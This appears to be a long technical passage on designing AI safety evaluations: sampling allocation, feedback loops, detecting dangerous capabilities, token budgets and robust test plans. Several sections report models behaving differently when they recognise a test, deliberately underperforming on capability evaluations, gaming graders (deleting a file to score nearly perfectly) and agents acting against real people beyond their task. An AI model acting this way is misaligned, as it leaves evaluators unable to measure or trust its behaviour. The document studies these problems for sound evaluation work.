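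These assumptions are reasonable for some driving simulations, where Arief and colleagues estimate that 1,000 runs taking about 400 seconds could replace 3.7 months of plain sampling. They are much harder to defend for language models. Nobody knows the distribution of future prompts, and a model may refuse an explicit request for dangerous instructions more easily than a disguised one, which breaks monotonicity. Arief and colleagues suggest that a learned transformation of the inputs might restore monotonicity, but they offer no guarantee for such cases. Evaluators of language models can still include every known type of failure in the proposal, but this doesn't account for unknown ones.

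### Usage that differs from the assumed usage

A wrong usage share causes bias even if every region's failure rate is correct. Suppose that after release many more people use the assistant for long autonomous tasks, so D's share rises from 0.1% to 1% and the share of ordinary use falls by the same amount. The true harm per use becomes 0.147, about 2.6 times the estimate. The overall failure rate rises by only 41%, from 0.218% to 0.307%, so a developer who tracks only that rate would see a much smaller change.

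The evaluator can correct this error without new tests by multiplying the old failure rates by the new shares. But the tests were allocated to suit the old shares, and 148 tests are too few for D, which now accounts for two-thirds of the harm. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.026, nearly three times as large as before.

Shifts within a region are harder to notice. In the importance sampling example, 5% of the requests in region C asked for laboratory procedures, and the model failed on 38.1% of those. If that 5% doubles to 10%, C's failure probability rises from 2% to 3.9% and the total harm from 0.0569 to 0.0930. C's share of all use stays the same, so updating the regions' shares would not correct the estimate. The evaluator would have to draw new tests from C or treat the procedure requests as a separate region.

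Researchers who test autonomous systems in simulation often ignore this problem. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) assume that the distribution of operating conditions is known, and acknowledge that all failures then lie within the modelled conditions "by definition". For real deployments, they point to detecting unusual inputs and to calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible distributions. For example, if D's share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the second approach would give a worst-case harm of 0.147.

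### When past searches decide where to search next

Testers find more failures where they look hardest. Suppose two regions both fail 2% of the time, and a red team runs 900 tests in the first and 100 in the second. It will find about 18 failures in the first and 2 in the second. If the evaluator uses these counts as the next risk map, the first region will look nine times as risky and will again get about 90% of the tests.

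*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this feedback loop formally. It models a city with one officer and two districts as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the estimate of the red district's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

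If the two districts have equal crime rates, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value. The distribution of that value depends only on the prior, represented by the number of balls of each colour in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with three red balls and one black, the first district has an 87.5% chance of ending up with more than half of the visits and a 27% chance of getting more than 90%. The process never reveals that the crime rates are equal, however long it runs.

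If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting point and estimates of drug use as the true rates. One area should have received 56.7% of the visits, but its share approached 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but did not remove it.

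Ensign and colleagues fix the loop by correcting for effort. If the officer visits one of two districts 90% of the time and the other 10%, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the first and 10% of those discovered in the second. With two districts, this makes the number of recorded crimes proportional to the true rates. A similar correction weights each discovered crime in inverse proportion to how often the officer visits. An AI evaluator makes this second correction by dividing the failures in each region by the number of tests there.

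The loop can distort a risk map quickly. In the four-region example, suppose the evaluator starts with 500 tests per region and then allocates each round's tests in proportion to the failures found in the previous round. Region D produces about 50 of the 66 failures in the first round, so it gets about 1,530 of the 2,000 tests in the second. In the third round, D gets about 1,905 tests, and region C, the source of two-thirds of all harm, gets only 76.

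Dividing the number of failures found by the number of tests does not fully correct the bias if the tests in one region are also better at catching failures. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, study this problem in medicine, where doctors may test people more often if a disease is already in their family's records. If two groups have the same true risk, the ratio of their recorded risks equals the ratio of their chances of detection. In one simulation, the records captured 85% of cases among people with a recent recorded event and 5% among those with none. With equal true risks, the first group's recorded risk was 17 times the second's. When the first group's true risk was three times as high, its recorded risk was 48.7 times as high.

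Missing the same proportion of cases in every group has the opposite effect. Some people who had a recent event are counted in the group without one, which makes the groups look more alike. In one simulation where disease was common, a true risk ratio of 1.55 was estimated as 1.25.

Sharvit and Mandel also work backwards from a measured risk ratio to the true one. An earlier study had found that men with a known family history of prostate cancer had about 2.3 times the usual risk of the disease. If 52% of cases among such men are detected and 38% among others, the true ratio is about 1.7. They took these inputs from different studies, so the result is an illustration and not a new medical estimate. An AI evaluator could make a similar correction when different graders cover different regions. If human graders catch nearly every failure in one region and an automatic judge catches half in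 another, measured failure rates of 2% and 1% are consistent with true rates of about 2% in both.

Reports from users can create a further feedback loop, because people may stop reporting problems that nobody acts on. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a regulator who could handle only half of the expected workload from reports about AI systems. The problems the regulator handled had an average damage score of 559 when it took the highest-priority reports first, compared with 181 when it took reports in order of arrival.

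With feedback added to the simulation, sources whose reports the regulator handled more often than expected became more willing to report, and the others became less willing. Over time, experts' incentive to report grew and ordinary users' incentive fell. Security problems became less common, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. The simulation assumes that people respond this way, so it shows what could happen but is not evidence of how real users behave. It still gives evaluators a reason not to treat a fall in user reports as proof that a region has become safer.

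### When the model recognises a test

An evaluator can choose the right inputs and weights and still get a biased result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the tests in a region, fails those with probability t, and otherwise fails with probability p, as in real use. The measured failure rate is then wrong on average by

a × (t − p).

The number of tests does not appear in this formula. If the model recognises 80% of the tests in region C and fails only 0.2% of those, C's measured failure rate averages 0.56% instead of 2%. The estimate of total harm averages 0.0295, about half the true value. Its standard error also falls, from 0.0090 to 0.0066, because fewer failures mean less variation.

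Passing every test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises some of the tests as tests. Normally, 300 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never fails those, the correct limit is about 5%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit.

The bias may be largest in the regions where most of the harm occurs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers are probably not yet using models for. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are. In the four-region example, these tasks would mostly fall in C and D, the two regions with most of the harm.

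A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without intending to deceive anyone. Any consistent difference between test prompts and real ones, such as their structure or the absence of typing errors, can be enough to cause this. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to features of test prompts from one that strategically changes its behaviour to pursue different aims in tests and in real use. The two can give identical results in an evaluation.

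There is fairly strong evidence that models can tell evaluation from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal states that sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" produced in six open models, and used the difference to score other prompts. Given one benchmark question and one real user's message, the score at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

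The models rarely mentioned that they recognised a test. On an honesty benchmark, a judge found no sign of test recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score correlated only weakly with whether an answer mentioned a test (below 0.19 for every model). Searching transcripts for phrases such as "this is probably a test" would therefore underestimate *a*.

Removing such phrases does not necessarily remove the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of optional label in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The models still behaved differently in tests and normal use, with a gap of 7.0% for one model and 65.3% for another. Because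 the researchers trained the models to do this, the experiment shows that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, but not how often it arises without such training.

Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's harmful behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire finding that models that mention being tested look safer than they are. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting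 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as when they did not.

The bias can also go the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test and there seem to be no real consequences. The direction may depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator therefore cannot treat the measured failure rate as a lower limit on the true one, or correct it by a standard factor.

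Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

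## Dangerous capabilities: when the result is a maximum

A rate of misbehaviour is an average over many uses, whereas the result of a test for dangerous capabilities is a maximum, the most dangerous thing the system can do. A model that can plan a working attack on a power grid is dangerous even if it fails at a thousand other tasks and almost nobody asks it for such a plan. Sampling errors affect a maximum differently from an average.

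In an unbiased average, these errors cancel over many repetitions. But the highest level seen in testing can't exceed the highest level the system can reach, unless a test wrongly records a success. So sparse testing can only lower the estimate. Reweighting can't fix this, because weights apply only to observed results, and the missing success was never observed. More tests help only if they are hard enough to reveal the missing ability.

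### The highest detected level

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, on which the system has a true level Y. The *test sensitivity*, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. The tests in a short stretch of length dy succeed with probability r(y) dy if the system has reached that stretch. Tests above the true level always fail. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test succeeds.

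For the estimate to be y or lower, every test between y and Y has to miss. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the short stretches in between gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of detecting that the system has crossed a danger threshold T is

1 − e^(−k(Y − T)).

Suppose the true level is 6 and the threshold is 5.5. With a sensitivity of 2 per unit, the evaluator detects the crossing 63% of the time. Suppose instead that the evaluator thought levels above 5 were out of reach and ran only a tenth as many tests there. If the tests are independent and equally good, the sensitivity in that range falls to 0.2 and the chance of detection to 9.5%. In about nine rounds out of ten, the evaluator will find nothing above the threshold, which seems to confirm the belief that led it to run so few tests there.

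A 95% chance of detection requires k(Y − T) to be about 3, the same 3 as in the 3/n limit for clean runs. Here that requires a sensitivity of 6, which takes thirty times as many tests as the evaluator ran in the neglected range.

The average estimate is about 1/k below the true level when that level is well above the bottom of the scale. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula, the average estimate minus the true level, makes it negative.) With a sensitivity of 2 everywhere, the estimate averages 5.5. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 5 and 0.2 above it, the estimate averages about 4.7, well below the threshold that the system has already crossed.

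An evaluator who knew k could correct the average by adding 1/k. But Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, and concluded that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer. It is probably hardest to infer at levels that no model has reached, because there has never been anything for the tests to detect at those levels.

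### Where on the scale to test

Bova and colleagues also calculate how late the warning comes as models improve. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one unit per period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other:

| Where the tests are sensitive | Chance of never detecting the crossing, stronger tests | Same, weaker tests | Average delay if detected, stronger tests | Same, weaker tests |
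|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | close to 0% | just under 10% | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Mainly below level 6 | about 10% | about 40% | just under 0.5 | 1.27 |

The delays in the second row are shorter only because they leave out the crossings that the tests never detect. If the threshold lies above level 6, where the tests are sparse, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, so the stronger set's advantage at lower levels is almost no help.

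If the evaluator puts most of the tests above level 6, they will probably detect the crossing, but about one period later than with even coverage. Until then, the estimate stays far too low and doesn't show that the system is approaching the threshold.

They therefore advise dividing each period's budget between severe tests and tests near the current frontier. Testing only near the frontier means guessing where it is from earlier estimates. Those estimates were already too low, so the next tests are also too easy and the error grows. An evaluator who tests only for the danger threshold sees no upward trend and may cut the testing budget just as the danger approaches. The numbers in these simulations are illustrative, and the paper does not say what the split should be. Gekker and colleagues, writing as practitioners, also recommend mixing difficulties and including some tests below the danger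 threshold to track progress.

The hardest test also limits the result, because if a model passes every test, the evaluator knows only that its level is at least that of the hardest one. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to remain challenging for years are "saturated in months". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

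### One scale or many

Using a single danger scale simplifies the mathematics, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. If capabilities lay on one scale, a better model would do at least as well as a weaker one on every task, apart from chance variation. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

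Separate scales make the detection problem harder. Suppose the tests with a total sensitivity of 2 are divided equally among four unrelated dangers, and the system has crossed the threshold in only one of them. The sensitivity for that danger is 0.5, and the chance of detecting the crossing falls from 63% to 22%. Some dangers arise only from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, so a model can look safe when each ability is tested separately and still be dangerous when it uses them together.

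An easy task can also be more harmful than a difficult one. For example, a model might easily run thousands of simple scams, which could do more damage than one difficult break-in. An evaluator who orders tests by difficulty would then rank the scams too low.

The model also assumes that tests never give a false positive. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI model that "solved" a cybersecurity exercise by writing out a command and its correct output without running the command, because the exercise was in its training data. In another case, an AI system had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

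One false success has little effect on an average but can determine a maximum. If a system takes 100 independent tests above its true level, each with a 1% chance of a false success, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes the system look more dangerous than it is. Gekker and colleagues recommend overlapping tests, so that a second test can check a surprising result from the first.

### Longer attempts or more attempts

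A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it reduces sensitivity mainly at the top of the scale. AISI measured the effect with the *80% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the higher limit also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year.

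AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a related study with the company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

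More tokens help much less on some tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of AISI's findings, raised the limits on five benchmarks for six models. They let each model submit many answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right (on HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they took the best score). They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens:

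| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) | Success, one long attempt | Success, ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
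| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because their usual limits were already high. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

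Ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on every benchmark, but only when the total budget was large enough. Splitting helped from about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only from at least 9 million on FrontierMath. With smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The best split for last year's models may therefore give this year's models too few tokens per attempt.

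For example, suppose a dangerous task in region D takes at least 10 million tokens, and the model succeeds 10% of the time when it has 50 million. A budget of a billion tokens allows 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each, with an 88% chance of at least one success. The same budget allows 400 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, all of which will fail. From those 400 failures, the evaluator would calculate an upper limit of 0.75% on the success rate. That limit is correct for attempts of 2.5 million tokens, but an attacker can use more tokens per attempt.

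An average success rate doesn't show which kind of budget is needed. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The 5% could mean that the model solves every task once in twenty attempts, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. More short attempts would reveal what the model can do only in the first case. Results for each task can distinguish the two cases.

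The rule for counting a success also matters. To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. That is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a task the model solves 10% of the time passes this rule only 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success is enough. Because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, AISI's stopping software requires more data at very low success rates.

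Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into getting the best performance out of a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit further answers raised success by 25.2 percentage points when the evaluators told them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The higher figure is more relevant to dangers where the attacker can check each attempt, for example by testing whether malicious code runs. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup for all tasks and regard their results as a lower bound.

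Comparisons with people can be uneven in the same way. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that human researchers scored about twice as high as the best AI agent in the original results for PaperBench, a test of replicating machine learning papers, but had four times as much time. joelbkr adds that the difference in time may have been reasonable when the results appeared in April 2025, because the best models at that point stopped improving after a few hours.

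Better elicitation may not be enough if a model underperforms on purpose. Bova and colleagues cite tests in which Apollo Research observed models doing this on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and they expect it to reduce sensitivity most at high levels of danger. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a separate section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

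### Cheap screens and expensive studies

Long attempts and expert studies cost too much to run for every model and every danger. Evaluators can instead start with a cheap *screen* and run the expensive study only if the screen's result exceeds a set level, the *trigger*. OpenAI also combines a cheap stage of frequent automated tests with an expensive stage of occasional expert "deep dives".

If the screen misses a share m of dangerous models, and the study detects a share d of those it receives, the chance of detecting a dangerous model is

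(1 − m) × d.

With a screen that misses 20% and a study that detects 95%, the total is 76%. Even a perfect study would raise it only to 80%, while halving the screen's miss rate would raise it to 85.5%. The evaluator can often do this by lowering the trigger, at the price of more false alarms. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, the screen costs $1,000 and the study $100,000:

| Design | Dangerous models sent to the study | Harmless models sent to the study | Average cost per model | Dangerous models detected |
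|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trigger | 80% | 10% | $18,000 | 76% |
| Low trigger | 95% | 30% | $37,500 | 90% |
| Study for every model | 100% | 100% | $100,000 | 95% |

The low trigger gives most of the benefit of studying every model and uses less than half the budget that would take. A model that passes the screen still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous with the high trigger, compared with 0.8% with the low trigger.

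Lowering the trigger doesn't help if the screen can't produce the evidence. A screen limited to 2.5 million tokens will miss every capability that takes 10 million, even if a single success is enough to trigger the study. A second screen with the same token limit won't help either. Two screens that each miss 20% will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but they will still miss 20% if they fail for the same reason.

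AISI tests models at several token limits, including very high ones for the hardest tasks, and checks whether performance is still improving as the limit rises. It aims to use these checks to define a "minimum informative budget" for an evaluation, so that it can judge when runs are long enough. If performance were still improving at the highest limit, that would be a reason to run longer attempts, even if the model had not yet solved a dangerous task.

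In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a much cheaper measurement that shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone would miss any danger that arises in that stage.

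To measure a screen's miss rate, the evaluator has to run the full study on some models that the screen cleared. This takes more models than most evaluators have. If the full study finds nothing dangerous in ten cleared models, the share of dangerous models among those cleared could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit). Results from older models may not apply to newer ones, which gain more from long attempts. A screen with a fixed token limit is therefore likely to miss more as models improve.

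Sometimes the expensive stage isn't available. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. During the pause, AISI could not have followed up a worrying result on a cheap cyber screen with its most severe tests, and the lack of a higher result would not have been evidence that the model was safe.

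## Dividing the budget, guarding against a wrong prior and reporting

The four methods differ in the aims they suit, the information they need in advance, and how easily an evaluator can notice that the prior was wrong.

| Method | What the evaluator must know first | Aim it serves | What it can conclude | When a wrong prior shows | When it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | Each region's usage share, and its severity if the aim is to estimate harm | Estimating, or ruling out a danger in a region with enough tests | A failure rate for each region and for all use | Failures turn up in a region that seemed safe | A region has so few tests that all pass, or the usage shares are wrong |
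| Importance sampling | How likely each test is in real use relative to the proposal, and roughly where failures lie | Estimating rare failures | A failure rate for the inputs or answers that the proposal covers | A few tests have most of the weight, or the average weight is far from 1 | The proposal almost never reaches some of the failures |
| Adaptive testing | The same as for stratified sampling, plus a rule for moving tests | Estimating or finding, depending on the rule | A failure rate, if the estimate allows for how the tests were moved, or a list of failures | The pilot contradicts the prior | The pilot finds no failures and the rule stops testing the region |
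| Red-teaming | Which harms are worst and which attacks might work | Finding | That a failure is possible, but not how common it is | A search finds failures in a low-priority region | Nobody searches the region |

None of the four can correct a wrong severity, and wrong usage shares come to light only when the evaluator checks them against logs. Because the methods miss different things, it makes sense to combine them. One plan for the 2,000 tests in the four-region example is:

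1. Fix the aim, the regions, the weights and any danger threshold before running a test.
2. Reserve a floor of 100 tests for each region and 200 tests for a random sample of real use.
3. Set aside 1,200 tests to allocate by risk weight.
4. Run the floor first and use its results to correct the weights for those 1,200.
5. Spend the last 200 tests searching for failures in regions C and D, where one failure does the most damage.
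6. Keep the results of the search out of the estimated failure rates.

If the prior is exactly right, the 1,800 tests that count towards the estimate give a standard error of 0.0102 for harm per use. Allocating all 2,000 by risk weight would give 0.0090, so the protection and the search together raise the standard error by 13%.

For dangerous capabilities, fixing the aim includes agreeing on a threshold. Gekker and colleagues advise doing this at the design stage, because a dispute during the final assessment is far more damaging. They recommend a threshold that is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and lets experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Much better at hacking" is too vague for experts to agree on. Gekker and colleagues give the more precise example of malicious code that can move through a network with a high probability of getting past standard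 security software.

### What a floor costs and what it protects

The table shows a floor of 100 tests per region, with the other 1,600 allocated by risk weight. In the last two rows, the evaluator believes the failure rate in region D is 0.1%, but it is actually 10%.

| Belief about D | Floor | A | B | C | D | Variance above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 141 | 394 | 1,317 | 148 | 0% |
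| Correct | 100 | 213 | 415 | 1,153 | 219 | 4% |
| 100 times too low | None | 151 | 422 | 1,410 | 17 | 52% |
| 100 times too low | 100 | 221 | 438 | 1,228 | 113 | 3% |

With a correct prior, the floor raises variance by about 4%. With the wrong one, it reduces the increase from 52% to about 3%. The increase is slightly smaller with the wrong prior only because D's 113 tests happen to be closer to its ideal number, 148, than the 219 it gets with the correct prior. The floor also makes the error bar more trustworthy, because D's tests are much less likely to all pass. The chance of that is about one in six with 17 tests and about one in 150,000 with 113.

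A floor helps much less in a region that needs a large share of the budget. If the evaluator instead believes that region C fails 0.02% of the time, when the true rate is 2%, a floor only reduces the variance from 2.8 to 2.5 times the lowest possible. The plan therefore runs the floor tests first. The first 100 tests in C have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 2% if the evaluator's belief were true, so a failure there is strong evidence that C needs more tests.

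If the allocation keeps changing as results come in, the evaluator can spread the floor over the whole evaluation. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, describes a rule that usually follows the estimated best allocation but sometimes picks a region by fixed probabilities. The share of these exploratory tests can shrink over time, but slowly enough that every region would keep getting tests if the evaluation never ended. For example, if the share is 1/√t at test t, about 88 of the 2,000 tests are exploratory, or 22 per region. Hait calls such a floor "not cosmetic", because a region that gets no more tests leaves uncertainty that further testing elsewhere can't remove.

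An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger may need a larger floor. Showing that D fails less than 1% of the time, for example, still takes 299 tests with no failures.

### The random sample and the search

The random sample of real use is meant to find regions that aren't on the list, which a floor can't protect. If 0.5% of real inputs are uploaded files and nobody has thought of them, 200 random inputs have a 63% chance of including at least one. Reading logged inputs without running the system on them takes little of the budget, and reading 600 raises the chance to 95%. Any input that doesn't fit the description of its region is a reason to redraw the boundaries before the main round.

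If the evaluator uses the floor's results to change the allocation, a plain average of all the tests in a region is biased, as described under adaptive testing. The evaluator can avoid this by combining the two rounds' averages with a weight chosen in advance. Morikawa and colleagues' TS-Neyman method is an alternative, but it also starts with a pilot of at least two tests in every region.

The search should start with the prompts most likely to fail. For example, Broadwater and Broadwater rank prompts that have passed so far by predicted risk. Pooling the search results with the random tests would distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose 19 of the 189 random tests in D fail, and a red team then causes 60 failures in another 200 attempts there. The pooled failure rate is 20% instead of 10%, which raises the estimate of total harm by 18%. The evaluator can still use the search to define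 new regions, as long as they then measure those regions' failure rates with fresh random tests.

### Defensive mixtures

Importance sampling needs similar protection, because a proposal can almost never reach some of the failures. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a fraction a of the tests from real use and the rest from the original proposal. With r(x) for an input's probability in real use and g(x) for its probability under the original proposal, the new proposal is

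q(x) = a × r(x) + (1 − a) × g(x).

Since q(x) is at least a × r(x), the importance weight r(x)/q(x) can never exceed 1/a. For rare failures, the variance is then at most about 1/a times that of plain sampling, however bad the original proposal is. Hesterberg usually set a to between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems or less reliable proposals.

If the original proposal is good, the protection adds little error. Hesterberg used 40 draws to estimate the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds 2.326. The true chance is 1%. The typical error was 1.57 percentage points with plain sampling, 0.26 with a proposal centred on 2.326, and 0.27 when a tenth of the proposal's draws came from the standard curve instead.

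The earlier example with two failure regions shows the effect of a bad proposal. The system fails above 3 or below −2.4, but the evaluator knows only about the upper region and centres the proposal there. The true failure probability is 0.00955, and the evaluator runs 2,000 tests.

| Fraction from real use | Largest possible weight | Chance of seeing no failure below −2.4 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
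| 0 | No limit | 99.99% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 19% | 0.0064 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.03% | 0.0029 |
| 100% | 1 | Almost zero | 0.0022 |

At 10%, the evaluator will probably discover the second region, but the estimate is less precise than with plain sampling. At 50%, the estimate is nearly as precise, and the evaluator is almost certain to see the missing failures.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (Owen, 2014) describes how Owen and Zhou (2000) refined the method by combining mixtures with control variates, which are quantities whose true average the evaluator already knows. For example, if the importance weights average 1.2 instead of 1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted tests, and the evaluator can adjust the estimate. Owen also shows how to estimate the best mixture fractions from the results. When the original proposal is learned from data, *Error Bounds for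 Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives an error bound with two parts. One part comes from errors in the learned proposal and shrinks as the safe fraction grows. The other part grows with the safe fraction, so the safe fraction should be larger when the learned proposal is less accurate.

With language models, the evaluator can mix the altered and original models once per answer or once per token. Angell and colleagues mix them at every token, which caps only each token's weight. If the original model has a 90% share at each token, the weight of a 100-token answer can still reach (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000. To cap the weight of a whole answer at 10, the evaluator has to draw a tenth of the answers entirely from the original model.

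A defensive mixture also does little for rare regions. Hait shows that capping the weights at 1/*a* is the same as giving every region at least *a* times its usage share. With *a* at 10%, that guarantees region D an average of 0.2 tests out of 2,000, so D still needs its own floor.

### Planning for several priors

An evaluator with several plausible priors can look for an allocation that works reasonably well under all of them. Suppose D's usage share might be 0.1% or might rise to 1% after release, with ordinary use falling by the same amount. The table shows the standard error of harm for three plans:

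| Plan | A | B | C | D | If D's share is 0.1% | If D's share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 0.1% | 141 | 394 | 1,317 | 148 | 0.0090 | 0.0261 |
| Best for 1% | 84 | 236 | 790 | 890 | 0.0113 | 0.0151 |
| Compromise | 112 | 315 | 1,053 | 520 | 0.0098 | 0.0164 |

The compromise minimises the larger of the two losses relative to the best plan for each case. Its standard error is about 9% above the lowest possible in both cases. An evaluator who instead minimised the largest standard error would choose the plan for 1%, because there is more harm to measure in that case.

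Hait minimises the widest confidence interval across a set of usage mixes. The best allocation is the ordinary one for a single "least favourable" average of the mixes, so the evaluator needs to search only averages of the mixes instead of all allocations.

The same approach works for failure probabilities. *Screen Before You Add* (2026) applies Neyman allocation to the largest variance that each region could have. For example, if an evaluator knows only that no region fails more than 10% of the time, the largest possible variance is the same in every region, so the evaluator divides the tests in proportion to usage share times severity. This allocation already worked well under stratified sampling.

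An evaluator who knows nothing about the regions can divide the tests equally among them. *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* (2025) shows that a nearly equal split minimises the worst-case loss relative to a better-informed allocation. With four regions, the variance under this split is at most four times the lowest possible, and in the example it is just under twice the lowest possible.

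The quality of a worst-case plan depends on which input distributions it considers. *Distributionally Robust Stratified Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Multiple Uncertain Input Models* (2023) compared four ways of describing how far the true input distribution might be from the assumed one. The robust plan had a much lower worst-case variance than the standard method under all four, but the size of the worst case depended heavily on the description. A plan that considers too few distributions can miss what actually happens, while one that considers every conceivable distribution wastes tests on implausible ones.

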